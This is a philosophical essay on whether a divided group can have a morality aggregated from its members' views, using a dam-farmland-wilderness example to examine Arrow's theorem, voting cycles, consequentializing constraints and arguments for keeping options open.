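# Can a group's morality be an aggregate of its members' moralities, and should a divided group aim at flexibility?

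## The question and the argument behind it

A group's morality, if it has one, is a set of moral views that belongs to the group rather than to any one person in it. People often talk as if groups have such views, saying that a church condemns usury or that a country regards torture as wrong. Some philosophers take this talk as shorthand for what the members think. Others hold that a group can have a moral view in its own right, possibly one that none of its members shares. Much of the technical side of the dispute comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of ways to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one.

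A group with a morality of its own could use it to decide which future to work towards. If the group has none and its members disagree, it is much less clear what it should aim at. One proposal is that it should keep its options open rather than settle on a particular future.

### Three owners and a valley

Ana, Ben and Chloe own a valley together and have to decide whether to lease it for a dam, clear it for farmland or leave it wild. Each has a moral view of the options, which is different from a view about what would suit them. Ben, for example, would make the most money from the dam but thinks it is morally the worst option.

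- **Ana** puts the dam first, then farmland, then wild. She cares most about relieving hardship. The dam would bring power and flood protection to poor towns downstream, and farmland would at least feed people.
- **Ben** puts farmland first, then wild, then the dam. He thinks the owners owe most to the few families who live in the valley. Farming would give them work, a wild valley would leave them where they are, and a dam would drown their houses.
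- **Chloe** puts wild first, then the dam, then farmland. She counts the animals and plants for their own sake. A dam would flood the valley floor and spare the slopes, while farming would clear both.

Every option is somebody's best and somebody else's worst.

Each of these lists is a moral ranking, an ordering of states of the world from morally better to morally worse. A state of the world is a complete way things are or could have been, so "the dam" is shorthand for many states. A state includes how things came about, where that matters morally. A valley flooded after all three owners signed the lease and a valley flooded after Ana forged Ben's signature are different states, even if the water level is the same. A moral judgment is cruder than a ranking. It is a yes-or-no verdict on a moral proposition, such as "building the dam is wrong". Suppose that Ben and Chloe say yes to this proposition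 and Ana says no.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the members' rankings or judgments and returns one for the group. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is always adopting Ana's view. On whether building the dam is wrong, the first rule returns yes and the second returns no. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List (2014) argues that it is a mistake to look for a fact about what a group thinks in aggregate before somebody has fixed the rule.

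### Two uses of "morality"

"Morality" can be used descriptively, for a code that some person or group actually holds, or normatively, for the code that people ought to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes the normative code as the one that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions. It could be a code that no person or society has ever endorsed. Ana's ranking is her morality in the descriptive sense, whether or not she is right about the valley.

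Describing a group's morality gets harder as the group gets bigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a large, mixed society may have no single code that it treats as the most important. People also often side with their religious group's code against their society's. So even in ordinary usage, a group's code can differ somewhat from what its members accept.

Suppose Chloe is right that leaving the valley wild is the best thing the owners could do. Then they have a reason to leave it wild, even though two of them don't see it and even if the group itself holds no moral view. Anyone who argues from "this group has no morality" to "there is nothing this group ought to bring about" has moved from the descriptive use of "morality" to the normative one without saying so. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz can make that move more easily, because they think the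 only moralities are the ones people and societies actually have, but everyone else needs a further argument.

### Two senses of "aggregate"

Whether the owners' morality is an aggregate of their separate moralities depends on what "aggregate" means. It may mean a summary of what all members, most members or the average member thinks. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought that talk of group attitudes never meant more than this. In his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that "all or most industrial workers are so minded". Such a summary exists for any collection of people, including everybody born in a given year, even if nobody in the collection knows or cares about it.

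"Aggregate" may also mean something determined by members' attitudes. In this sense, the group's attitude cannot change unless some member's attitude changes, but it may be one that no member holds. Suppose a shepherd has grazed the valley for forty years without legal title, and all three of the owners' plans would end her grazing. The owners agree that they owe her a payment if and only if three conditions hold, but they disagree about which of the conditions hold.

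| | Her long use gives her a claim | Her loss is serious enough to call for payment | Paying falls to the owners, not the state | The owners owe her a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When asked directly, the owners all say they owe her nothing, so that is the summary of their views. But they might have set up a council whose charter requires it to vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows from them. Each condition would pass by two votes to one, and the council would have to conclude that the owners owe her a payment, even though none of them believes it. List gives a smaller version with two conditions, in which one member in three still accepts the conclusion. Adding a third condition removes that last supporter.

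Given the charter, the council's verdict depends entirely on what Ana, Ben and Chloe think. If they amended the charter so that the council voted on the conclusion instead, the verdict would flip even though nobody had changed their mind.

So the same three people, on the same afternoon, yield opposite results in the summary and in the council's verdict. The verdict can't be inferred from the summary, and anyone who inferred the members' views from the verdict would be wrong about all three. Similarly, most of the owners think building the dam is wrong, but that doesn't settle whether the three of them, as a body, have any view about it.

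The council's verdict is not automatically a group value either, meaning a moral ranking or judgment that people ascribe to the group itself and use to explain or guide what it does. List calls this kind of status a corporate attitude and reserves it for groups organised well enough to count as agents, with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. He thinks the United States Supreme Court arguably qualifies, but the people who happen to be on Times Square at a given moment do not. The three owners are somewhere in between. There is a fair case that the verdict is the group's own if the council runs the valley and pays the shepherd because of it, but if nobody acts on the verdict, it is only the result of a calculation.

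### The argument for flexibility

The case for keeping options open, in the form that links it to all this, runs as follows.

1. A morality is an evaluation of possible states of the world.
2. The members of the group have evaluations that conflict.
3. No combination of the members' evaluations is the group's own morality.
4. So the group has no end state to aim at. (An end state is a particular state of the world, or a narrow set of them, that a group sets out to bring about.)
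5. So the group should aim at flexibility, meaning the range and worth of the options that a choice leaves open for later.

For the valley, flexibility roughly means not flooding it yet. A wild valley can still become farmland or a reservoir, and farmland can go back to scrub in time, but a dam is close to permanent. Waiting also happens to give Chloe what she wanted, at least for now, and Ana may reasonably find that suspicious.

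The five steps are a reconstruction from pieces that different authors wrote for their own purposes. The economist Friedrich Hayek comes closest to the whole chain in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he argues against central economic planning. He argues that a single plan for a whole economy requires a ranking of every need of every person, which amounts to a "complete ethical code", and that no such code exists. Nobody could write one, he says, because no mind can take in more than a small fraction of other people's needs. There are only many partial scales of value, which can exist "only in individual minds" and are often inconsistent with each other. This covers steps 2 and 3 pretty well. Hayek compares people who agree to have a plan, without agreeing on its purpose, to travellers who commit to a joint journey before choosing a destination. They may all end up making a trip that most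 of them did not want.

Hayek also has something close to step 5. He thought people are most likely to agree on common action where its object is "a means capable of serving a great variety of purposes". But he was predicting where people will agree, while step 5 is a recommendation. He would not accept step 4 as it stands, because he thought an organisation that people form around shared ends does have its own system of ends within a limited sphere. His main remedy for disagreement is to let each person follow their own values within their own domain. This works badly for the owners, because a dam would flood all of their shares at once.

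James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice (the economic study of politics), make the move from step 3 to step 4 most plainly in the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They write that unless one accepts some "organic" conception of the group, it is hard to see why its decisions should be directed at any specific goal. The decisions are just what results when individual choices go into an agreed procedure. In a 1988 article, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan put the underlying premise more bluntly, writing that once one rejects the organic picture, the values of individuals are "the only values that exist".

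The shepherd's case gives some reason to doubt that premise. Buchanan could answer that the council has an output but no values, and List that a group's value could be nothing more than an output that reliably guides what an organised group does. Much of the disagreement over step 3 depends on which of them is right. Both could accept that summaries are only summaries, so pointing that out does not help decide between them.

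On step 5, Buchanan had a different reason for favoring decisions that do not stay fixed. Econlib (2013) quotes him welcoming the instability of majority voting because a "guaranteed rotation of outcomes" lets people who lose one round win a later one. His concern was the treatment of minorities. But rotation depends on later winners being able to undo what earlier winners did, so Ben and Chloe can use his reasoning to argue against the dam in particular.

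The philosopher William MacAskill gives a recent version of the conclusion in *Viatopia* (2026), a Forethought essay on what society should aim for as it develops AI far more capable than people. He warns against picking an ultimate end state and recommends, among other things, "preserving optionality". Earlier generations were confident about their utopias and wrong, he argues, so a society should put itself in a good position to find an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like. This argument doesn't depend on step 3, because MacAskill could grant that humanity has a morality of its own and still recommend keeping its options open. The forum post *Optionality Preservation* starts closer to the five steps, from the facts that people disagree about values and that any way of aggregating them is contestable. It then moves from groups to AI systems, which it claims have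 strategic reasons to keep many futures open. So refuting step 3 would defeat one argument for flexibility but not the others.

### What could count for or against each step

Step 1 calls for conceptual analysis, which tests a definition against cases it should cover. The obvious objection is that a morality may be a code of conduct rather than a ranking of states.

Step 2 is true of the valley by stipulation, but for real groups it is an empirical claim that is easy to overstate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that much apparent moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. For example, two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The same would be true of Ana and Ben if they disagreed only about whether the dam would hold back floods. The essay still expects only limited convergence. Almost everyone values health,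 wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for a wide variety of goals, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on the goals.

Three kinds of evidence bear on step 3: impossibility theorems, which are the best known, argued cases, and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* summarizes the most famous theorem as showing that in general there is no single preference, combining everybody's tastes and values, for a group to decide by. Such theorems prove that no aggregation rule meets every condition on a certain list. No theorem settles whether a group lacks a morality because its rule breaks one of those conditions. Argued cases, like the shepherd's, address more directly whether a group can have a value that none of its members has. Experimenters can compare the verdicts that groups reach with the ones their members gave beforehand. A gap between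 the two would count against treating the group's verdict as a simple summary of those earlier views, though the members may just have changed their minds in discussion.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Through bargaining, the owners could agree on farmland with a wild strip along the river, each for a different reason. They would then have an end state but no common morality. Buchanan and Tullock leave a similar gap, since they allow that a group may have goals that its members widely share. Results on combining people's plans, rather than their moral rankings, are relevant to this gap.

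Step 5 relies on decision theory, the study of rational choice, to explain when keeping options open is worth the sacrifice. Experiments and historical records can show whether people and institutions do keep options open, and what they have lost by doing so, but cannot show by themselves that anyone ought to. If the group has no morality, the "should" in step 5 cannot come from the group's morality. It has to rest on reasons that Ana, Ben and Chloe each have separately, or on a normative morality that binds them whatever they think. It is not obvious that Ana has any such reason, since she believes that people downstream are suffering now for lack of a dam.

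## Conceptual analysis: is a morality an evaluation of possible states?

The argument for flexibility starts from the claim that a morality is an evaluation of possible states of the world, which we can test only once it has an exact form. We can define a morality as a set of states, one of which is the actual one, together with a moral ranking of all of them. The ranking must be complete, so that for any two states, one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, so that anyone who ranks the dam no lower than farmland, and farmland no lower than a wild valley, also ranks the dam no lower than a wild valley. In *Consequentialize This*, Campbell Brown (2011) uses nearly this structure to represent a theory of what is good.

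The owners' lists are small fragments of such rankings. Ana's full ranking also has to place states where the dam bursts, where it is built on a forged signature, and where it is built when nobody downstream is poor. Twenty yes-or-no facts distinguish more than a million states, and Ana has never thought about most of those states, so a complete ranking is an idealisation. Marking one state as actual keeps morals apart from facts. If Ana learned that the towns downstream already had good levees and a power station, she might stop backing the dam without changing her ranking.

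### What would have happened

Suppose the owners sign the lease and the valley floods. Chloe thinks they acted wrongly, and to defend that she has to compare the flooded valley with a wild one that does not exist. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek (2024) points out that an act nobody performs has no consequences. If only actual consequences counted, signing the lease would have both the best and the worst consequences of all the owners' options, because no other option has any. So Chloe has to talk about what would have happened, and the set of states has to include some that never came about.

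She also needs a way to pick the right non-actual state for the comparison. On David Lewis's account, "if they had left it wild, the town would have stayed dry" is true when the town stays dry in all the wild-valley states that are most similar to the actual one. But the weather is chancy, and a storm floods the town in some of those states and not in others, so it is true neither that the town would have stayed dry nor that it would have flooded. Hájek adds that small changes in what people do alter which children they conceive, and then all of those children's descendants. He concludes that there is usually no complete state that would have resulted from an act nobody performed. Some philosophers hold that there is always such a state, though we can't know which. The problem also affects anyone who gives long-term consequences any weight, which includes most people who believe in duties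 and virtues.

Hájek repairs this by using chances. If a psychopath wires a doomsday device to a fair coin, there is a one-in-two chance that billions of people would die. That chance is enough to condemn the act, even though it isn't true that they would die. Such chances exist even for acts that nobody performs.

The repair requires a change to the definition. Suppose Ana ranks a dam that holds above farmland, and farmland above a dam that bursts. Her ranking doesn't settle whether a dam with a 1% chance of bursting is better than farmland, because it doesn't show how much better or worse each state is. She needs either to assign each state a number for how good it is or to rank gambles as well as states. With that addition, the definition can handle the problem about "would have".

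### Tastes, values and everything else

The economist Kenneth Arrow put rankings like these at the centre of social choice theory in his article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and then in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In the article, Arrow assumes that each person can order all conceivable "social states". A social state specifies what everyone owns, how much everyone works and what the community does together, including the statues it puts up.

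Arrow distinguishes two ways a person may order states. Tastes order states by what the person directly consumes in each. Values also take into account the person's general standards, such as a belief in equality. Ben would rank the dam first by his tastes, because it makes him the most money. Arrow thought that markets respond only to tastes and that values are what matter for judging the social good. But his "values" cover all of a person's desires, including the desire to be richer than the neighbours. Ben's ranking by values would reflect both his profit and the drowned houses, so it could differ from his moral ranking, which puts the dam last.

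Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence, uses moral words about as widely in *The Meaning of Right*. He identifies "right" with a huge and mostly unconscious computation that covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else. He treats this computation as fixed. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because by "right" he means the standard he has now. Similarly, Chloe can rank a future in which she has come to love the reservoir below one in which she still has the valley.

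Yudkowsky also describes how acts get their value from the states they lead to. If a child on a railway track should live, then someone should flip the switch that stops the train, and so should pull the string that flips the switch, and so should press the button that pulls the string. The best-known objection to the definition is that an act's value does not always come from its outcome.

### One killing to prevent two

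Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, somebody else will kill two. Many people think you still may not kill. Ranking states with killings in them very low doesn't capture this view, since two killings are worse than one and the ranking would favour killing the one.

Brown gives a short proof that no ranking shared by everyone can capture such a constraint. A milder case illustrates the proof. Ana, Ben and Chloe have each promised the shepherd not to sign anything before spring, and they all accept that you may not break your own promise even to stop others from breaking theirs. If Ana had to choose between a state in which only she breaks her promise and one in which only Ben breaks his, she would have to choose the second. Ben would have to choose the first. A ranking they both followed would therefore have to put each state above the other.

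The proof assumes that Ana and Ben could face the same pair of states, and Brown admits that someone could reject this assumption. If a state includes how it came about, then it includes whose choice it was, and perhaps no two people ever face the same pair. A shared ranking could then put "Ana had the choice and kept her promise" above "Ana had the choice and broke it", even if keeping it leads to two other broken promises. Deontologists disagree about whether bystanders should rank states that way. The forum post *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* contrasts "robust" deontologists, who think everyone should prefer that Ana act permissibly, with "quiet" ones, who think the constraint binds Ana but the rest of us should hope she does whatever is best overall.

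The more common reply is to give each agent a separate ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the general method, which is to take whatever features of acts a theory treats as wrong and rank outcomes that contain them low. For constraints, the ranking also has to depend on who is acting. Ana ranks the state in which she keeps her promise and the other two break theirs above the state in which only she breaks hers. Her reason is that she has a special responsibility for her own promises.

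This works for Ana, but a problem arises when the owners combine their rankings by majority vote. Ana prefers the state in which Ben and Chloe break their promises, while Ben and Chloe each prefer the state in which only Ana breaks hers. The group therefore ranks Ana's breaking her promise higher by two votes to one, although all three owners accept the same principle about promises and think that she may not break hers.

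Each of them really ranks pairs, each consisting of a state and the person from whose position it is viewed. Brown shows that a theory's verdicts don't determine how a pair with Ana in it compares with a pair with Ben in it, because moving Ana's pairs up or down relative to Ben's wouldn't require anyone to act differently. So whoever designs an aggregation rule can either ignore whose position each ranking comes from, which is how majority voting went wrong, or make comparisons between positions that the members' moralities don't supply. Brown concludes that on views of this kind there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise, but a different one for each person.

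Howard (2022) argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that constraints are compatible with a single shared value if people assess states in the first person. Everyone can then value the same thing, "that I keep my promises". An organised group might have a first-person point of view of its own. The owners' council could refuse to break its promise to the shepherd even if breaking it would stop two neighbouring councils from breaking theirs. That refusal seems hard to derive from rankings that concern the owners' personal promises.

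Some views do not fit even a personal ranking. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a polite guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is gone, the guest may take only the small one. A ranking of slices would have to rank the medium one equal to the small one and also below it.

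The obvious fix is to rank "taking the biggest slice on offer" rather than slices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends such detailed descriptions because people care about politeness, which is not a property of the food. But Dietrich and List point out that if each option's description includes everything about the choice, no option ever appears twice, and some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. The definition used here allows states to be that detailed where the details matter morally, so it is hard to refute but rules out very little.

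### The reasons behind a ranking

All three owners think they owe the shepherd nothing, but for different reasons. A definition that mentions only verdicts would count that as complete agreement. Dietrich and List point out that two moral theories can permit exactly the same acts for different reasons. Derek Parfit thought this was true of the best versions of three rival traditions in ethics.

A ranking of all possible states captures more of a person's reasons than a ranking of three plans does. A neighbour, Dan, might rank the plans just as Ana does, but only because he admires large engineering works. He and Ana would disagree about how to rank states in which the dam relieves nobody's hardship. Most differences in people's reasons will affect their rankings somewhere, if the rankings cover enough states.

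The remaining case is two theories that agree about every possible state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier regards these as one view in two notations, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, but the encyclopedia's own example suggests that they are different views. One person thinks acts are right because they produce the most pleasure. Another thinks acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. They agree about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God wills the torture of children, she would have to call it right, and the other person wouldn't. So you can't tell from a ranking how somebody's moral views would change if their other beliefs changed, and that matters a lot in a group whose members argue with each other.

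Another objection is that we rank states with broken promises low because breaking promises is wrong, so the ranking can't be what makes it wrong. This is a fair point against anyone who offers the ranking as an explanation, but the argument for flexibility only needs rankings that match people's moral views. Seth Lazar, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, turns his own duty-based theory into a ranking only so that he can apply decision theory to it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether one should convert a theory as more important than whether one can, and for this limited purpose it seems that one should.

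The definition of a morality could also include reasons directly. Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and which sets of properties outweigh others. Yudkowsky's computation includes every argument that would sway him if he heard it, so his present values only approximate his morality. On this view, Ana and Ben's moralities might be closer together or further apart than they look. Anyone combining them would have to choose between their current rankings and the ones they would have after hearing every argument, and the results could differ.

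### Any preference at all?

A ranking of states by the number of paperclips in them is a morality under the definition, and so is a ranking by how rich Ben is. Arrow saw this and accepted it. He wrote that one cannot formally distinguish a person's dislike of factory smoke on their own land from their "extreme distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa". He added that deciding which preferences should count is itself a value judgment.

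People who want a narrower definition need a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one, which is that your morality can't be a guide you would prefer others not to follow. This excludes "make yourself rich", since Ben would rather his competitors didn't follow it. But it allows "make Ben rich", which Ben would like everyone to follow. It also seems to exclude quiet deontology, because quiet deontologists sometimes hope that other people will break the constraints. A test based on content does no better. Every society's morality includes some concern about harm, but people also morally condemn acts that harm nobody, such as burning a flag.

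A more promising idea comes from psychologists, who distinguish acts that people think wrong only because of a local convention or authority from acts they think wrong regardless. The definition can use this distinction because the set includes states with different customs. If Chloe ranks clearing the valley just as low in states where everybody approves of it, her objection doesn't rest on convention. However, this test still wouldn't exclude the paperclips.

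The choice of test affects which rankings a group aggregates. If Ana persuades the others that Chloe's concern for plants is really a taste for scenery, she has removed Chloe's ranking before any aggregation rule is applied. This is a good reason to keep the formal definition wide and to argue openly about what counts as moral.

### When the group's code comes first

The question so far has been whether a group can get a morality from its members' moralities. Several accounts start with the group instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who takes morality to be a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation and conflict. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition includes practices, institutions and technologies, which could not all exist in one person's mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes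 morality as a set of mostly unwritten norms that informal institutions and social sentiment enforce, and he suggests that a society with perfect law would have little need for it. If these accounts are right, Ana's morality is her version of a code that existed before her, and the question should be how members' moralities arise from the group's, rather than the reverse.

Jackson and Pettit's *Moral Functionalism* makes a related claim about language, that words like "right" get their meaning from their role in a theory called folk morality. This claim is less of a threat, because Ana and Ben can share the meaning of "right" and still rank the valley differently.

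The cooperation accounts have known weaknesses. Some moralities are dysfunctional and don't help anyone cooperate, though a defender can answer that they are still moralities, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. It is also unclear whether Curry can separate morality from law, since law reduces conflict too. Dissenters are another difficulty. If morality is just the group's code, then the first person to condemn slavery in a society that approved of it was either mistaken about morality or talking about something else. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in a case where three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it. He says that a fair division is a third each, regardless of what everyone thinks is fair.

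Even if the code came first historically, and Ana may have learned her morals from her parents' church, a code that people enforce by disapproval lasts only while enough of them go on disapproving. Members' attitudes could therefore still determine the code, though not their moral rankings alone. Suppose each owner privately sees nothing wrong with selling land to outsiders but condemns it in public because they expect the others to be shocked. The group then has a working rule against selling that no member believes in.

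### Could a group have a morality?

If a morality is just a ranking, a group can easily get one from any aggregation rule that returns a complete and transitive ranking, including the rule of always copying Ana's. Arrow's theorem concerns what a rule must give up to return such a ranking every time. But the ranking becomes a group value only if the group uses it, and the group can use it without aiming at the top-ranked state. Brown notes that some outcomes, such as falling asleep, are harder to reach by aiming at them.

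A group must meet more conditions to have a morality that includes constraints. It can have a ranking tied to its own position only if it can act and make promises as a group, as the council can. If a morality also includes reasons, even a unanimous ranking may not be enough to give the group a morality, since the owners could share it for incompatible reasons.

On the code view, it is normal for a group to have a morality, and a hermit is the puzzling case. But a code may not identify an end state to aim at. Suppose the owners' only shared rule is that nobody may flood a house without the householder's consent, and the valley families refuse. If we rank every state that breaks the rule below every state that doesn't, the dam comes last, and farmland and wilderness tie for first. The owners would then have a group morality but no single end state. So the argument for flexibility may not need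 its boldest premise, that a divided group has no morality of its own. It could be enough that the group's morality rules out some states and leaves the choice among the rest open.

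## Theorems on combining moral rankings

The simplest way to combine Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings into a group ranking is to have them vote on the options two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the dam to farmland, so the dam wins that vote two to one. Ana and Ben prefer farmland to a wild valley, so farmland wins that one. A transitive ranking would then have to put the dam above the wild valley, but Ben and Chloe prefer the wild valley to the dam. Whichever option the owners pick, two of the three would rather have another.

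The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. In practice, they mean that whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If the owners vote first between the dam and farmland, and then between the winner and a wild valley, the wild valley wins. Starting with farmland against the wild valley leads to the dam, and starting with the wild valley against the dam leads to farmland.

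Switching to another fair rule does not help with these rankings. If we replace "dam" with "farmland", "farmland" with "wild" and "wild" with "dam" throughout, we get the same three lists, but each belongs to a different owner than before. So a rule that treats the owners alike and the options alike has no basis for ranking any option above another. The Borda count, which here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, gives every option six points. A three-way tie can be called a ranking, but it doesn't give the owners an end state to aim at.

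### Arrow's theorem

Most disagreements are less symmetrical than this one. Arrow asked which rules would return a usable group ranking whatever the members' rankings turned out to be. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, there are five conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of complete and transitive rankings, with ties allowed. For three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations.
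- It always returns a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- If every member ranks one option strictly above another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group shares in every case, whatever the others think.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

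Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

The valley's cycle shows why. Take a rule that meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators, and suppose that Ana and Ben get their way whenever they agree, as they would under majority voting. Both prefer farmland to wild, so the group does too. The group must also compare the dam with wild. If it ranks the dam higher, it sides with Ana alone against Ben and Chloe. If it doesn't, then wild is at least as good as the dam and farmland is better than wild, so farmland is better than the dam, and the group sides with Ben alone against Ana and Chloe. Either way, the group sides with one owner against the other two on some pair of options. By independence, that owner will get their way whenever the three divide over that pair in the same way.

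This power extends to other pairs. Suppose Ana is the one who wins on the dam against wild, and she ranks the options dam, wild, farmland, while Ben and Chloe both put wild first. The group puts the dam above wild because Ana does, and wild above farmland because everyone does, so it must put the dam above farmland. We assumed nothing about how Ben and Chloe compare the dam with farmland, so Ana settles that pair whatever they think. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that she is a dictator.

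The proof began by supposing that two of the owners always prevail when they agree. All three always prevail when they agree, by the unanimity condition. Now split the three into Ana on one side and Ben and Chloe on the other. The same argument as before shows that either Ana can prevail alone or Ben and Chloe can prevail together.

The proof relies on rankings that the group's members don't actually hold. The economist Ian Little objected to this in 1952. If people's tastes changed, he wrote, we would have "a new world and a new order", and we need not require the new order to resemble the old one. His objection is reasonable for someone who only wants a verdict on the views people hold today. It is harder to make for someone who thinks members' attitudes determine the group's morality, because that is partly a claim about what would happen if the attitudes changed. Such a person has to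 consider many combinations of rankings, though they can still reject independence.

Buchanan objected to the second condition because he thought Arrow was expecting a group to be rational in the way a person is. Arrow later answered that transitivity keeps the result from depending on the path taken to it. The owners' agenda problem is an example of that dependence.

### What each way out costs

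The first condition is the easiest to relax, because real people may disagree only in certain ways. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people never cycles if the options can be placed on a line so that everybody likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The valley options seem to form such a line, from wild to farmland to dam, ordered by how much the valley is altered. Ana's and Ben's rankings fit this line, but Chloe's doesn't because she puts the middle option last. If she swapped farmland and the dam, farmland would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

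No other line works either, because nobody may rank the middle of the three options last, and every option for the valley is last on somebody's list. Morreau (2025) makes this point about three-person cycles in general in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people closer to the pattern Black described. But Chloe has a decent reason for her ranking, since farming would clear the slopes and a dam would spare them. A rule that works only when nobody reasons as she does isn't much use to her group.

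Another way out is to ask the owners for more than a ranking. They could grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the group could judge each option by its middle grade.

| | Dam | Farmland | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Ben | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Chloe | Poor | Terrible | Excellent |
| Middle grade | Poor | Good | Acceptable |

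Under median grading, farmland comes first. Median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and in a 2012 interview Arrow described grading as a possibility his theorem had left out. But it requires "good" to mean the same thing to everyone. If Ana were a sterner grader and called farmland "poor", the wild valley would come first, even though nobody's ranking had changed. Sen found the same problem with numbers, since measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another avoids the impossibility only if those strengths can also be compared between people.

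One can also drop independence and keep the rankings, as the Borda count does. If Chloe moved farmland above the dam, the Borda scores would change to seven for farmland, six for wild and five for the dam. Farmland and wild used to tie, but farmland would now be ahead, even though all three owners still compare the two as before. The Borda count can also reward lying. If Chloe really preferred farmland to the dam, she could bring wild back into a tie for first place by pretending to rank farmland last.

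Finally, the group could leave some pairs unranked. This allows a rule that treats everyone equally, but the rule doesn't settle many of the choices that people disagree about. A smaller change, which keeps the ranking complete but drops transitivity for ties, helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that it leads to rules under which every member of some subgroup has a veto.

### When ideal advisers disagree

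The owners' rankings so far may reflect ignorance and bias. Some philosophers think moral facts consist in what people would prefer without those defects. Roderick Firth, for example, proposed that an act is right if any fully informed, disinterested and consistent observer would approve of it. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what the moral facts would be on such views if people without those defects still disagreed.

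The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that fully rational advisers with the same information could not disagree. On his account, a fully rational person's desires have a justification that other people could also recognise as one. If two such advisers disagreed, neither could regard their own preference as justifiable to the other. Adler replies that this argument works only if "it fits the values I grew up with" doesn't count as a justification. Someone could impartially favour much higher taxes on that ground, and nothing in the ordinary idea of rationality obviously forbids it. He concludes that it is reasonable either to accept or to reject Smith's view.

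If the advisers can disagree, we need a rule for combining their rankings. Adler keeps Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions and requires that every adviser count equally. He also requires that one option be morally at least as good as another if every adviser ranks it at least as high. Unlike Arrow, he lets both the advisers' rankings and the resulting moral ranking leave some pairs unranked. He proves that if the advisers could have any rankings at all, and there are more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. When two advisers rank a pair of options in opposite orders, neither option is better, nor are the options equally good.

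If ideal versions of Ana, Ben and Chloe kept their rankings, there would be no fact about which plan for the valley is best. This is different from a tie, because if the dam and farmland were exactly equal in value, any improvement to the dam would put it ahead. Suppose the dam company offered to build new houses for the displaced families, and all three advisers agreed that this improved the plan. Ben could still rank the improved dam below farmland while Ana ranked it above, so it still would not be better than farmland.

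Smith suggests at one point that if ideal advisers didn't converge, there would be no moral facts at all. Adler's rule shows that this doesn't follow. Adler compares three otherwise identical options in which nobody tortures any babies, somebody tortures ten, and somebody tortures 100,000. It is hard to believe that ideal advisers would disagree about those, so the rule would rank them. They could more plausibly disagree about whether a physical injury is worse than a loss of liberty or a period of pain.

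Adler argues against limiting the Unanimity Rule to the second sort of question and using majority voting elsewhere, where disagreement is limited and voting works well. If only the advisers' preferences fix the moral facts, the same pattern of preferences should produce the same pattern of facts, whatever the subject. So if the advisers could disagree in every possible way about some set of three options, the Unanimity Rule has to govern every set of three, and likewise for larger sets. Moral differences would then be recognised only where the advisers more or less agree.

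Adler doesn't insist on this result, granting that someone could think the rule leaves too much unranked and reject independence for that reason. He is more doubtful about bringing in strengths of preference. He notes that people say curing Ron's headaches would do more for his life than a bigger television would, but that nobody says giving to one charity rather than another would do more for Ron's "moral satisfaction". People do say that murder is much worse than theft, so this argument may be too hasty. But such remarks compare two wrongs within one person's view, and don't show how to compare Ana's "much worse" with Ben's.

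Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also idealizes people before combining their wishes, but for a practical purpose, which is to give an extremely powerful AI a goal. He proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more is the simplest of these conditions. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. The condition of having grown up farther together has no counterpart in Adler's model, and might remove some disagreements before any rule for combining wishes is applied.

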